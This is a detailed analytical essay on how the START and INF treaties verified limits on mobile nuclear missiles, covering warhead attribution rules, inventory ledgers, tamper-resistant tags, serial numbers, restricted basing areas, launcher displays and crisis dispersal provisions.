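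The two sides agreed on the numbers for existing missiles. For a new type, START relied on flight tests, as SALT II had. The number would be at least the most reentry vehicles the missile had carried in any test. Simulated releases counted too, because otherwise engineers could have practised releasing ten reentry vehicles while the missile carried three.

A country could still have tested a large missile with only a few reentry vehicles and added more later. For most new types, START therefore set a minimum warhead count based on throw-weight, roughly the weight of the payload a missile can carry. The minimum was 40 percent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a 100-kilogram reentry vehicle would count as at least four warheads, even if it had flown with only one.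 Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient.

The resulting totals could differ from the real number of warheads, most of all for bombers. START counted each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, although each could carry up to 20 of these missiles. It counted each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers as eight warheads, although each could carry up to 16 missiles. With full loads, the United States could have had 1,500 uncounted warheads and the Soviet Union 1,440, so a ceiling of 6,000 warheads could have allowed roughly 7,500.

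Nitze answered that bombers normally carry less than they can hold, and that crews can easily change the load. A fixed number removed the need to check each aircraft. The undercount was also about equal on both sides, and bombers are too slow to be much use in a surprise attack. The rule also suited the United States. Officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that bombers mattered more to American forces than to Russian ones, and that they had put the bombers' flexibility ahead of better verification.

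The case for attribution is stronger for missiles. American intelligence was highly confident that it could monitor the number of warheads that should count for each missile, but it could not reliably monitor how many a deployed missile carried. In 1990 the Soviet Union announced that it had cut the load on all its SS-N-18 submarine missiles from seven warheads to three. The Director of Central Intelligence acknowledged that American intelligence could not tell whether this was true, but START still counted each SS-N-18 as carrying three warheads.

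The SS-N-18 also illustrates a risk of "downloading" a missile, which meant reducing the number of warheads attributed to it. A country might secretly put some back. START banned this and limited each side to 1,250 such reductions. For later reductions of more than two warheads per missile, the owner also had to replace the platform that held them, but START provided no way to check that the owner had destroyed the old platform.

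Inspectors could check actual warhead loads ten times a year. If one missile in 20 carried too many warheads and each inspection covered one missile picked at random, inspectors would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and 92 percent within five years. The Senate committee thought these inspections would help show over time whether the Soviet Union's successors were overloading "at least" their silo missiles, which implies less confidence about mobile ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw little military benefit in overloading, but the committee pointed out that countries sometimes cheat for reasons that make little military sense.

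New START later counted the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, so attribution was not the only workable method. But the treaty still counted each bomber as one warhead, a number that the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* calls arbitrary.

### Four limits on mobile missiles

START's limits on mobile missiles covered the spare equipment as well as the force on duty.

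| Limit | What counts towards it | Concealment scenario it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 warheads | Deployed mobile missiles | Adding extra launchers and claiming that they are empty |
| 250 missiles | Non-deployed mobile missiles, including no more than 125 for rail launchers | Keeping a large stock of reloads |
| 110 launchers | Non-deployed mobile launchers, including no more than 18 on rails | Pairing spare launchers with spare missiles |
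| 30 transporter-loaders | Vehicles that carry road-mobile missiles and load them onto launchers | Reloading quickly in the field |

Neither side had more than 1,100 mobile warheads when it signed, so that limit only prevented growth. The other limits made it harder to use legal spares as a second force. A base could keep only two spare missiles and two spare launchers of each type, and had to store the missiles separately from the launchers. Larger stores of missiles had to be at least 100 kilometres from the areas where launchers of the same type operated.

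The limit on transporter-loaders was especially useful because a reload missile has little value if nobody can lift it onto the launcher. START banned these vehicles for missiles with several warheads, and neither side declared any for its single-warhead missiles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. If a satellite had photographed a Soviet transporter-loader, the United States could have asked why the Soviet Union had not reported it.

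The 250-missile limit was the only part of START that could force a country to destroy missiles. A country that destroyed a silo could put the missile in storage, but it had to get rid of any spare mobile missiles over the limit. There was one exception, which in practice covered only the SS-25. If the Soviet Union had retired the type by eliminating or converting all its operational launchers, the leftover missiles would not have counted towards the 250. They would have had no legal launchers outside places such as test ranges, so the gap was small unless the Soviet Union had also hidden launchers.

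New START dropped the limit on spare missiles. Ford (2010), in *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, objected that Russia could legally send any number of nuclear-armed reloads into the field with each mobile launcher, which might take less than four hours to reload. The treaty's limit of 800 launchers, including non-deployed ones, restricted how many missiles Russia could fire at once but did not address Ford's concern about a second salvo.

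Ford also noticed that New START defined a mobile launcher as "self-propelled". A launcher on a railcar needs a locomotive to move it, so it might not have counted. Ford acknowledged that the treaty's main text supported the opposite reading and invited the administration to correct any mistake. But if Ford was right, the definition would have exempted all rail-mobile launchers, however well inspectors did their work.

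### An illustrative ledger

Counting rules also make it possible to check the figures against each other. In an invented example, a country starts the year with 300 deployed mobile missiles and 100 spares. During the year, its plant ships 40 new missiles, crews fire 10 in tests, and workers destroy 20.

| Entry | Missiles | Main way for the other side to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed at the start | 300 | Satellites and inspections at bases |
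| Spares at the start | 100 | Inspections at declared sites |
| Left the plant | +40 | Inspectors' count at the gate |
| Fired in tests | −10 | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| Destroyed | −20 | Inspectors watching the destruction |
| Must exist at the end | 410 | New declaration, checked at bases and declared sites |

Moving a missile from storage to a launcher changes the first two lines but not the total. Under START, each side had to report most changes within five days and update all its figures every six months. If the country in the example declared 300 deployed missiles and 95 spares at the end of the year, the other side would know that 15 missiles were missing, even if it had not seen them leave.

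A cheater who wanted to remove those 15 missiles from the records would have to falsify another entry as well. Claiming that crews had fired them would be hard, because a test flight is easy to detect. Faking their destruction would be no easier. According to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, inspectors had to confirm the type and number of missiles beforehand and watch workers burn or blow up the rocket stages, unless the workers had first removed the fuel as a liquid.

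The easiest false entry would be a claimed accident. If a country judged that it had lost a missile in an accident, it only had to notify the other side, and the missile was no longer counted. One such loss might be believable, but 15 in a year would look very odd.

The ledger's main weakness is its opening figure. Suppose the country had 430 missiles at the start but kept 30 of them in an undeclared warehouse. At the end of the year it would have 440, but the ledger would show 410. The ledger would still be 30 short after ten years, even if inspectors counted correctly at the gate and at the destruction of missiles, and every declared site held the right number.

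An opening figure that was too high would also help a cheater. If the country declared 100 spares but had only 70, it could later add 30 from a secret plant without exceeding the declared total. This would be riskier than hiding missiles, because inspectors could visit the declared storage sites soon after the treaty entered into force and find too few spares.

START's opening figures covered forces as of 1 September 1990, with an update due when the treaty entered into force. Listing a figure did not mean the other side accepted it, so the United States could challenge Soviet figures later. But a challenge needed evidence, and the Senate committee called the overall ability of American intelligence to monitor non-deployed mobile ICBMs "questionable".

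American negotiators had also pressed for inspectors at the rocket motor plants and an account of every motor, which the United States could have compared with the number of missiles leaving the assembly plants. The Soviet Union would then have had to explain any surplus motors. The Soviets resisted, and the United States dropped the demand in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief American negotiator admitted to the committee that this left less confidence that nobody was secretly making extra missiles. Even counting motors would not have revealed complete missiles hidden before the count began.

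A cheater could also use the ledger to keep a hidden stock in good condition. It could send an old missile from the secret warehouse to be destroyed and hide a newer, declared one in its place, or fire a hidden missile in a legal test to find out whether the rest still worked. The totals would remain correct because the ledger records how many missiles exist, but not which ones. To make such swaps harder, START required every mobile missile to have its own serial number.

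## Serial numbers on missiles

Serial numbers let inspectors check whether a particular missile is one the owner has declared, as well as whether the totals add up. In the late 1980s, some American researchers hoped that marking missiles would do much more. Fetter and Garwin argued in their 1989 chapter, *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, that marks could give a limit many of the monitoring advantages of a ban.

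### A ban on untagged missiles

Suppose a treaty allows a country 500 mobile missiles. The other side makes 500 tags, one for each legal missile. Finding a single untagged missile then proves a violation, as finding a single SS-20 would have under the INF Treaty, and nobody needs to know how many missiles exist or where the rest are.

Ordinary inspections give much weaker evidence about a total. Fetter and Garwin imagined inspectors who find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The country might have 120 missiles at these sites, or only 50 that it moves around. Inspectors could settle the question by visiting every site on the same day, but that would take many inspectors and would reveal where all the missiles were, which mobile missiles are meant to prevent. With tags, inspectors learn something definite from each visit, even if they see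 only a few missiles.

For this to work, the owner must not be able to copy a tag, or it could put copies on its extra missiles. It also must not be able to move a tag without leaving traces, or it could tag whichever missiles the inspectors were about to see. The tag should therefore be on an essential part that is hard to replace. Fetter and Garwin gave the example of a tank with a tag on its fender. An army could move the fender from tank to tank, getting each one past the inspectors and into a secret warehouse. A tag on the turret would be much harder to misuse.

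The owner would also worry that a tag could guide an attacker to the missile by sending out a constant radio signal, or collect other secrets with a hidden camera. Fetter and Garwin suggested that the side making the tags could supply twice as many as the treaty required, so that the owner could pick half at random and take them apart.

Tags also need a very low false-alarm rate. If genuine tags often failed the test, inspectors would get used to failures, and a cheater could explain away an untagged missile as one more faulty reading.

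Even perfect tags would not provide everything that a ban does, because crews could still train on legal missiles of the same type. Fetter and Garwin called this a "possibly decisive difference" when they discussed tanks in 1989. They dropped the word "possibly" in *Tags* (1990), a chapter on conventional weapons in Europe.

### The chance of finding an untagged missile

Tags are also useless unless somebody sees the missiles from time to time. Fetter and Garwin calculated how often. In their example, a country has illegally put 100 untagged missiles in an area where its legal ones operate. Four times a year, inspectors search a randomly chosen 1 percent of the area and have a 20 percent chance of finding any given missile in the part they search.

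The chance of finding a particular illegal missile in one inspection is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500. But with 100 missiles and eight inspections over two years, the inspectors get 800 such chances. Their chance of finding at least one missile is therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)^(100 × 8) ≈ 80 percent

This formula does not include the number of legal missiles, but without tags that number would matter a great deal. With 500 legal missiles in the country, inspectors would expect to come across about eight missiles in two years if it was honest, and nine or ten if it had the extra 100. Chance alone could easily add one or two sightings, so seeing nine or ten would not prove that the country was cheating.

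However, the result depends heavily on the number of illegal missiles. With 20 instead of 100, the chance of finding one within two years falls to about 27 percent, and inspectors would need ten years to get back to 80 percent.

The formula also treats the missiles as hidden independently of one another. In practice, launchers often operate in units, so a searcher who misses one launcher will probably miss the others in its unit. If the 100 missiles were in ten groups of ten, each entirely inside or outside the searched area, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 51 percent.

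| Untagged missiles | Chance of finding at least one in two years |
|---|---|
| 100, scattered across the area | 80 percent |
| 100, in ten groups of ten | 51 percent |
| 20, scattered across the area | 27 percent |
| 20, in two groups of ten | 13 percent |
| Any number, stored outside the area | 0 percent |

The most important assumption is that the cheater uses the inspected area. If it keeps the missiles in a warehouse elsewhere, inspectors could search the area every day and find nothing.

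The example is therefore most relevant to a cheater who wants to mix extra missiles with legal ones. OTA described one version, called "hot bunking", in which illegal launchers take turns with legal ones at the same base, so a satellite would never see too many at once. Inspectors who arrived at short notice and read the tags would very likely catch an illegal launcher eventually, so OTA thought tags would help deter hot bunking.

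Fetter and Garwin doubted that inspectors would often get that far. The owner controls access to the missiles, and a cheater would rather invent a reason to delay or refuse an inspection than let inspectors find an untagged missile. The United States would then have to act on the refusal, or on signs that the cheater had moved missiles out just before the inspectors arrived. Fetter and Garwin also feared that tags could make such evidence less convincing, because other countries might come to regard an untagged missile as the only real proof of cheating.

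This is a serious objection to the claim that tags provide clear proof, but a weaker one to the claim that they deter cheating. A government with untagged missiles would have to keep them away from every place inspectors might visit. It would also have to handle them separately from tagged ones, and everyone who handled them would know about the violation.

### Glitter paint

The United States proposed at the START talks that both sides tag their mobile missiles. Fuller (2006), a former manager of the Department of Energy's tag research, recalls in the slides *US START TID Development Program* that the American laboratories working on the tags expected highly sophisticated cheating, backed by an unlimited budget, with no inspectors permanently present.

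Such an opponent could soon copy an ordinary serial number. *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, sets out rules that Tolk's colleague Don Bauder had developed about what can be copied. Anyone with the same technology can copy a designed pattern, as counterfeiters had done with the holograms on credit cards. Any surface feature and any flat pattern, however complicated, can also be copied. A random pattern with depth is the hardest to copy, because even its maker could not produce it twice.

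Sandia's reflective particle tag used this principle. Workers mixed flakes of a shiny iron mineral into clear plastic and painted the mixture onto the missile, where it hardened with the flakes at random angles. When an inspector shone a light on the tag, some of the flakes reflected it in a pattern that Tolk compares to a starry sky. Light from another direction produced a different pattern. The inspector's device recorded the tag under 20 lighting angles, and a computer compared the images with those from an earlier inspection.

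To copy the tag, a cheater would have had to place thousands of flakes at the right positions and angles. The plastic was also supposed to break into small pieces if anyone tried to peel the tag off.

But according to Fuller, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory secretly defeated the first version in about 1988 or 1989 for the Joint Staff, which works for the US military chiefs. After this failure, the Department of Energy expanded the research and usually had one laboratory develop a tag while another tried to defeat it. The US government spent about $30 million on the effort over six years.

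Some of the other ideas also had trouble. Hill, Dreasei and McCann (1994), in *Tagging RDT&E*, a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, describes the tests:

- **Ultrasonic tag:** This used the pattern of fibres already in a missile's casing, which a device read with sound. Different samples gave different readings, but the device too often failed to recognise a sample it had read before.
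- **Fibre-optic seal:** Light leaked between glass fibres in a way that was unique to each seal. The testers had problems with the connectors and the reader, and the seal still needed more development in June 1991.
- **Diode tag:** A patch of tiny electronic parts returned a distinctive radio signal. The signal changed with temperature, which was a serious flaw for missiles that spent winters outdoors.

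The sources disagree about how close the ultrasonic tag came to being usable. Fuller lists it as one of two technologies that the government accepted and prepared for deployment, along with an improved reflective particle tag. But Hill and colleagues report that its developers recommended shelving it after the tests. Their account was written closer to the events and describes the results in more detail, so it is probably more reliable on how well the tag worked.

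### Why the negotiators settled for less

START left out all of these tags. Fuller writes that the Bush administration gave them up in the last stage of negotiations, but he did not know why. He thought that either government might have found them too complicated or intrusive, or that the administration might have dropped them for political reasons.

Timing would have been a problem in any case. Hill and colleagues note that no tag was ready for production in 1989, when American officials were showing the reflective particle tag to the Soviet delegation. Testers held the first operational trial of prototypes in November 1990 and tried an improved version in April 1992, nearly nine months after Bush and Gorbachev had signed START. Fuller dates the government's acceptance of the two technologies to 1991 or 1992.

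OTA blamed the way the research was organised. As late as December 1989, the laboratories had concentrated on tags and tag readers and had not worked out a systematic way to use them to get the information a treaty needed. Fetter and Garwin had warned against this in 1989. They thought designing a good tag was the easier part and that researchers should first define the inspection system that would use it.

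Tags were also awkward to use on Soviet missiles because the missiles stayed in sealed canisters. To read a tag on the missile itself, inspectors would have had to open the canister or find a way to see through it. After the dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, Soviet officials were unlikely to welcome a foreign substance on the missile's casing and regular visits from inspectors with equipment to examine it.

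American researchers took such objections seriously. Sandia proposed a "buddy tag" that would be separate from the weapon. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues explain in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* that researchers from Sandia and Princeton returned to the idea decades later because owners might reject ordinary tags on nuclear warheads over safety and intrusiveness.

### The numbers START adopted

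START required numbers that the owner supplied and applied, instead of tags. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, Annex 6 to the treaty's inspection protocol, defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating production number made up of letters and digits. The owner used its own technology to put the number on the missile, and the definition also covered copies of the number. The rule applied only to mobile missiles, though New START later extended it to other weapons.

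The location of the serial number depended on the missile's age and how it was stored. On missiles that already existed when the two presidents signed the treaty, the owner had to number only the canister. On missiles that left the plant later, the owner had to number both the canister and the first stage, and tell the other side which canister number matched which first-stage number. Annex 6 calls this a "one-to-one" relationship, and the owner could not change the numbers afterwards. Missiles stored without canisters or in separate stages, such as the American MX, had the number on the first stage.

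Inspectors at the factory gate learned the serial number of each new missile before it left. Other inspectors could read the numbers at declared sites, after dispersal exercises, and when workers destroyed a missile. An escort from the owner's side chose where inspectors stood to read a number. If they couldn't see it from there, the owner had to repeat it on a visible part of the canister or stage.

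The inspectors could not open a canister just to check the number on the missile's first stage. They could read that number only if it was visible from outside, or if workers removed the missile from its canister to destroy it. For most of a missile's life, inspectors would probably see only the number on its canister.

The United States also used simple marks on some of its own missiles. Its Minuteman II and Minuteman III ICBMs had identical first stages, so it put permanent decals on them with the numeral II or III to help Russian inspectors count each type, according to the US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995). It also put decals on 26 first stages left over from the older Minuteman I. In May 1996 Russia was still insisting that a Minuteman I was a Minuteman III. The American delegation replied that this had no practical consequences,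 because START did not limit either type in storage. But the dispute shows that an owner's label identifies a missile only if the other side believes it.

### Copied numbers

A plain serial number is easy to copy, so a cheater could put a legal missile's number on an extra one. Inspectors would have no reason to suspect anything unless they saw the same number on both missiles.

Finding duplicate serial numbers can take a long time if there are many weapons. Fetter and Garwin considered an army with 20,000 legal tanks at 50 sites that adds 10 percent more tanks with duplicate numbers. Each week, inspectors visit two sites chosen at random, read the numbers on a tenth of the tanks and look for matches between the two sites. They have about a 1.4 percent chance of finding a match in any week, and about a 50 percent chance over a year. If the tags couldn't be copied, inspectors would only need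 to find one tank without a genuine tag, and they would have a 98 percent chance of doing so after visiting a single site.

Copied numbers are easier to catch in a small force. Suppose a country has 300 legal missiles and 30 extra ones with copied numbers. If inspectors recorded the numbers on 40 missiles chosen at random, their chance of seeing the same number twice would be just over a third. After 100 missiles, it would be about 95 percent. Tags that nobody could copy would be better, with a 98 percent chance of catching an extra missile after 40 readings, but plain numbers would work fairly well for a force of this size.

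These figures assume that inspectors could recognise a repeated number as a violation. If they saw the same number at one base in March and at another in June, the owner could say the missile had moved. Under START, the owner would normally have had to report such a move, so a false explanation would have had to be consistent with its earlier reports. A cheater could also copy the numbers of missiles that inspectors were unlikely to see, which would make them less likely to find a repeat.

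### A canister with a different missile inside

A cheater could also put a different missile in a canister with a genuine number. Fetter and Garwin saw that a canister could be reused many times if nobody checked what was inside. It could carry a missile from the factory to a secret site, where workers would remove the missile, and then return for "repairs" empty or with a dummy inside. Each trip would add one hidden missile without changing the number of canisters.

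Inspectors at a START factory could notice that the same canister had left more than once. The owner might say it was returning an old missile after repairs. For new missiles, the first stage would then also have to have left before, because each stage had its own number paired with the canister's. But if inspectors could not see the stage, they would have to take the owner's word for it.

Annex 6 was more useful against a cheater who wanted to keep a newer, declared missile and destroy an old hidden one in its place. If the declared missile had left the factory after the treaty was signed, inspectors could compare its recorded first-stage number with the number on the missile presented for destruction when workers took it out of the canister. The cheater would have had to put the newer missile's number on the old first stage. The missile it kept would then have the same number as one that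 officially no longer existed, so the cheater would have to remove that number or make sure no inspector ever saw the number.

Inspectors had no first-stage number to check on missiles that predated the signing. The owner could swap one missile for another of the same type, and the number on the canister would still be correct. This gap was large at first, because the whole Soviet mobile force in July 1991 was exempt from the first-stage rule, but it shrank as newer missiles replaced the old ones.

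Fetter and Garwin suggested closing the gap with seals. An owner could open canisters only at certain repair depots, with inspectors watching, and a seal would show if anyone had opened one elsewhere. One design wrapped the canister in a mesh made from a single optical fibre that carried light. Cutting the mesh to remove the missile would interrupt the light, and the tag would record the interruption. Technicians could still reach small parts of the missile through the mesh. But Fetter and Garwin acknowledged that inspectors would almost certainly have to be present when the canisters were sealed, and that seals would probably complicate maintenance.

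OTA noted that it would also be useful to check a missile just before a flight test. If inspectors had to find a valid tag before each launch, the owner could not use a legal test to find out whether missiles from a secret factory worked. A cheater might spend a great deal on counterfeiting a few tags for such tests, but inspectors could make this harder by adding more tags later. Annex 6 did not provide for inspectors to read the numbers before a launch.

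### Missiles that stay hidden

Neither plain serial numbers nor glitter paint would have revealed several hundred SS-25s in an undeclared warehouse. The missiles might have had no numbers at all, but that would have mattered only once someone outside the plot saw them. Identifiers on AI chips would have the same limitation.

Fetter and Garwin accepted this, but like OTA, they argued that a cheater would need a separate secret system for its hidden missiles, because it could not safely take an untagged missile to any declared site where inspectors checked tags. START's serial numbers constrained a cheater less than these tags would have, because it could send a hidden missile to a legal repair depot in a canister with a genuine number.

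Even so, the negotiators gave up less than the effort spent on glitter paint might suggest. Better tags would have made it much harder to mix hidden missiles with legal ones, but they would not have helped anyone find missiles that stayed hidden, which were what senators had mainly worried about in 1988.

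## Restricted bases and displays in the open

A mobile missile needs a launcher, but START put no permanent inspectors at the plants that built launchers, so the United States had to count launchers at their bases. This was awkward for the Soviet Union, because photographs good enough for counting launchers could also be used to target them.

However, a launcher's known position is out of date once its crew drives away, while the total number of launchers stays correct until someone adds or removes one. An owner can therefore accept showing its launchers now and then, as long as it can move them afterwards and never has to show them all at once. American officials had already worked on this problem for one of their own missiles.

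### 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters

The Carter administration planned to hide its new MX missiles among a much larger number of concrete shelters, preferably in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. *The MX Weapon System* (1981), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes 200 clusters of 23 shelters, with one missile in each cluster. A covered vehicle would move the missile from shelter to shelter. It would also carry simulators, dummies that nobody outside could tell from a real missile on its launcher.

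An attacker who did not know which shelters were occupied would have needed 4,600 warheads, one for each shelter, to be sure of hitting all the missiles. An attacker with a list of the missiles' positions would have needed only 200.

But the empty shelters would have made it easy to cheat. With a missile in every shelter, the United States would have had 4,600 MX missiles carrying ten warheads each. The Soviet Union therefore needed a way to verify that there were only 200 missiles without learning where they were.

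The Pentagon's main solution was to control how missiles got into the clusters. Workers would assemble the missiles and launchers in a separate area, in view of Soviet satellites. The loaded vehicles would be so large and heavy that they could reach the clusters only on specially built roads. A barrier would block the entrance to each cluster, and removing it to deliver a missile would leave marks visible to satellites. Soviet analysts could then count the missiles going in without having to track what happened inside.

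As a further check, each shelter would have two openings in its roof, covered by five feet of earth. At least once a year, crews would dig them out so that satellites could see inside. The crews would presumably have to remove the simulators first, since these were meant to be indistinguishable from real launchers. This would reveal where the missiles were that day, but the Air Force expected to be able to move all 200 within about nine hours.

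The barriers and roof openings were among extra features that would have cost about $1 billion. GAO thought some of these, especially the roof openings, were unnecessary because controlled assembly should already prevent anyone from adding missiles unnoticed. The Pentagon accepted that the Soviets did not strictly need every feature, but it hoped to set a precedent for Soviet mobile missiles.

GAO's argument works for a new missile, because satellites could have watched the force from the first delivery. It would not have worked for the SS-25, which the Soviet Union began deploying in the mid-1980s, before American inspectors started monitoring the gate at Votkinsk. Somebody has to look under the roofs to establish how many missiles were there at the start, because counting deliveries cannot show that.

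The Reagan administration cancelled work on the shelters in October 1981, according to *MX Missile, Shelter, Launch Methods Undergo Testing*. Six years later, it signed a treaty that required the Soviet Union to open roofs so that American satellites could observe what was inside.

### Open roofs at SS-25 bases

The INF Treaty did not limit SS-25s, but their bases were an obvious place to hide banned SS-20s. Under Article XII of the treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987), each side could ask the other to display launchers at a base for road-mobile missiles with ranges over 5,500 kilometres. In practice this meant SS-25 bases, since the United States had no such missiles.

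Within six hours of a request, the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at the base. It also had to bring every missile on a launcher completely outside and leave it uncovered until 12 hours after the request. The United States could make six requests a year, for one base at a time. It could not make requests for SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had closed under the treaty and converted for SS-25s, but American inspectors could visit those.

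A satellite could look for SS-20 launchers among the SS-25 launchers during a display. It could not see inside a canister, so an SS-20 missile disguised as an SS-25 would still have gone unnoticed.

The right to request displays was also temporary. It would expire after three years or when START entered into force, whichever came first. The three years ran out on 1 June 1991, two months before Bush and Gorbachev signed START and three and a half years before it entered into force. During those three and a half years, neither treaty gave the United States a right to see SS-25 launchers in the open.

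### Small bases inside large forests

START limited the number of mobile missiles, so it had to help the United States count launchers as well as recognise them. According to the US government's analysis of the treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the negotiators restricted where launchers could be because moving launchers were hard to count.

Under Article VI of the treaty text from the U.S. Department of State, each deployed road-mobile launcher was based in a "restricted area" of at most five square kilometres. Each restricted area could hold no more than ten launchers, all for the same type of missile, and was part of a "deployment area" of at most 125,000 square kilometres. A deployment area of that size is roughly as large as Pennsylvania and covers about as much land as the whole MX scheme would have.

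The rule on garages was especially useful. The garages in a restricted area could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared there, and since garages do not move, analysts could count them much as they had once counted silos. An extra launcher would have had to stay outdoors or use the garage of a legal launcher that was away, as in the "hot bunking" that OTA described. An owner that declared fewer launchers for an area also had to destroy, in place, any garages it no longer needed, according to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, another part of the government's analysis.

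START also made it harder to restore old launchers. After cutting up SS-23 launchers under the INF Treaty, the Soviets had welded sections back onto some of the vehicles to reuse them for economic purposes. START prohibited reattaching the pieces. It also required the owner to destroy the mechanism that raised the missile and to shorten the chassis by at least 78 centimetres.

A launcher in its garage was as easy to find as a silo, so its protection was its ability to drive away. Crews could take their launchers anywhere in the deployment area for training, maintenance or testing. They did not have to announce these trips, and any number of launchers could be out at once.

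The rules for leaving the deployment area were much stricter. Outside a crisis, a launcher could leave only to relocate to another declared site. The owner had to report the move and complete it within 25 days. No more than 15 percent of the deployed road-mobile launchers, or five launchers if that was more, could be relocating at once.

Missile trains could travel the whole rail network, so START allowed no more than half the rail-mobile launchers to be away on routine trips at any one time. The owner had to report the start and end of each trip. Trains carrying the same type of missile also had to have the same arrangement of cars, which made them easier to recognise.

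These boundaries affected what a single photograph of an SS-25 launcher could prove. Inside a deployment area, it would prove little because the launcher was allowed to be there, though analysts would know which base the launcher was supposed to belong to, since each area could contain only one base. Outside the deployment areas, a launcher would be a violation unless the owner had reported a move or the launcher was at another site on the treaty's list, such as a repair plant or test range.

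Ten deployment areas of the maximum size would have covered about 6 percent of the Soviet Union. In most of the rest, START worked almost like a ban on mobile missiles, because a single sighting of one was enough to show a violation.

### What owners could cover up

Both treaties banned concealment that would impede satellite monitoring, and both made exceptions for mobile missiles. The INF exception covered concealment within deployment areas that was "associated with normal training, maintenance and operations". START's exception covered bases and deployment areas and had no such condition. Under START, the United States therefore could not object to a net over a launcher in a Soviet deployment area on the grounds that it had nothing to do with training.

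At test ranges, however, owners were not allowed to conceal missiles or launchers, or to hide which missile went with which launcher. According to FAS, this ban was meant to help each side monitor what the other was testing. An owner does not need to hide a missile from attack during a test, so it gives up much less by accepting a ban on concealment there.

Displays suspended the exemption for a few hours at a few places chosen by the other side, where the owner had to leave its launchers uncovered.

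### One request, hour by hour

Under START, each side could request a total of seven displays a year of road-mobile launchers, missile trains and bombers. A request for road-mobile launchers could name one or more restricted areas at a single base, provided the launchers based there made up no more than 10 percent of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers.

Suppose the Soviet Union has 300 of these launchers, ten in each of 30 restricted areas. A single request can cover 30 launchers, or three areas. At eight in the evening, local time, the United States names three areas at one base. Soviet crews must open the roofs of all the garages there and park the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them by eight the next morning. They must leave the roofs open and the launchers in place until two in the afternoon.

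If a satellite photographs 30 open garages and 24 launchers, the Soviet Union may still be complying, because it has to display only the launchers in the restricted areas and the other six may be out in the forest. If the satellite photographs 31 launchers, at least one area contains more than ten, which is a violation whatever the national total is. A thirty-first garage would also be a violation.

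| | INF Treaty | START |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers covered by one request | All those at one SS-25 base | Those in chosen areas of one base, up to 10 percent of the road-mobile force |
| Position during the display | Completely outside the garages | Beside the garages or halfway out |
| Latest start after the request | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| End after the request | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| Requests each year | 6 | 7, including trains and bombers |
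| Period in force | June 1988 to June 1991 | December 1994 to December 2009 |

Because the hours were fixed, the Americans could time a request so that the launchers would be outside in daylight when a satellite was due to pass over. Clouds could still have spoiled the photographs, and under the treaty the Americans would have got the request back only if the weather had prevented the owner from holding the display.

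A display would have left Soviet launchers open to attack for six hours, and an American missile could arrive in about half an hour. But one request could expose no more than a tenth of the road-mobile force. The rest could stay in the forest, and the displayed launchers could join them afterwards.

A cheater could also have used the 12 hours to remove extra launchers. At an average of 30 kilometres an hour, a launcher could have travelled 360 kilometres in that time. A round deployment area of the maximum size would have a radius of about 200 kilometres, so an extra launcher based near the middle could have reached almost any part of it. In the six hours the INF Treaty allowed, the launcher could have travelled 180 kilometres.

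The limit still made cheating harder. With several days' notice, a cheating country could have sent extra launchers by rail to a distant warehouse and cleared away other evidence. With 12 hours, any base with extra launchers would have had to keep drivers and hiding places ready at all times, and a passing satellite might have seen the launchers leave.

If the cheater could not move the extra launchers in time, random requests would have had a fair chance of finding them. If the launchers were all in one of the 30 restricted areas, a request covering three areas would have had a 10 percent chance of including the right one. If the United States used five of its seven requests on road-mobile launchers and never asked for the same area twice, its chance over a year would have been 50 percent.

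### Counting launchers after an exercise

A cheater could explain a low count in a display by saying the missing launchers were out in the forest. START dealt with this by letting inspectors visit bases after large exercises.

Each side could hold two "exercise dispersals" in any two calendar years, each lasting up to 30 days. Any number of road-mobile launchers could leave their restricted areas, but they had to stay in their deployment areas. During a dispersal, the other side could not request displays or start routine inspections at the bases involved.

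At the end, the launchers had to return to their restricted areas, apart from any the owner accounted for separately. The other side could then send inspectors to a base. The inspectors added the launchers there to those that had not returned and checked that the total did not exceed the base's declared number.

This closed much of the gap that displays left, because the inspectors' count included launchers that were still away. But the owner decided when the exercise ended, so it could hide extra launchers before ending it. It would have had to keep them away from their base until the inspectors left, and risk a satellite finding them in the forest while the legal launchers were at base.

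### Suspending the checks in a crisis

Neither government would have accepted a duty to display its launchers when it thought a nuclear attack might be coming. Under Article XIV, either side could declare an "operational dispersal" and send out all its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. It could then suspend inspections, displays and almost all its reports to the other side.

A side that dispersed its forces and suspended checks still had to announce missile tests, because during a crisis the other side might mistake a test for an attack. It also could not claim afterwards that it had destroyed weapons while inspectors were absent. The other side could suspend the same checks without dispersing its own forces.

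Inspectors at the missile plants stayed at their posts. FAS explains that the two sides decided which checks could be suspended by considering whether a check might endanger the forces or reveal militarily significant information. The inspectors at Votkinsk counted the missiles coming out, but that count would not have helped anyone find a launcher in a forest a month later. So even during a crisis, the Soviet Union could not have sent new missiles from Votkinsk to its forces without the Americans counting them.

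START set no limit on how often a side could declare an operational dispersal or how long one could last. In a separate statement, the two countries agreed to declare one only in a crisis and expected this to be rare. A government could still have declared a false crisis to avoid a display. But announcing that all its long-range nuclear forces were dispersing would have drawn far more attention than a few extra launchers would have, and the other side might have dispersed its forces too.

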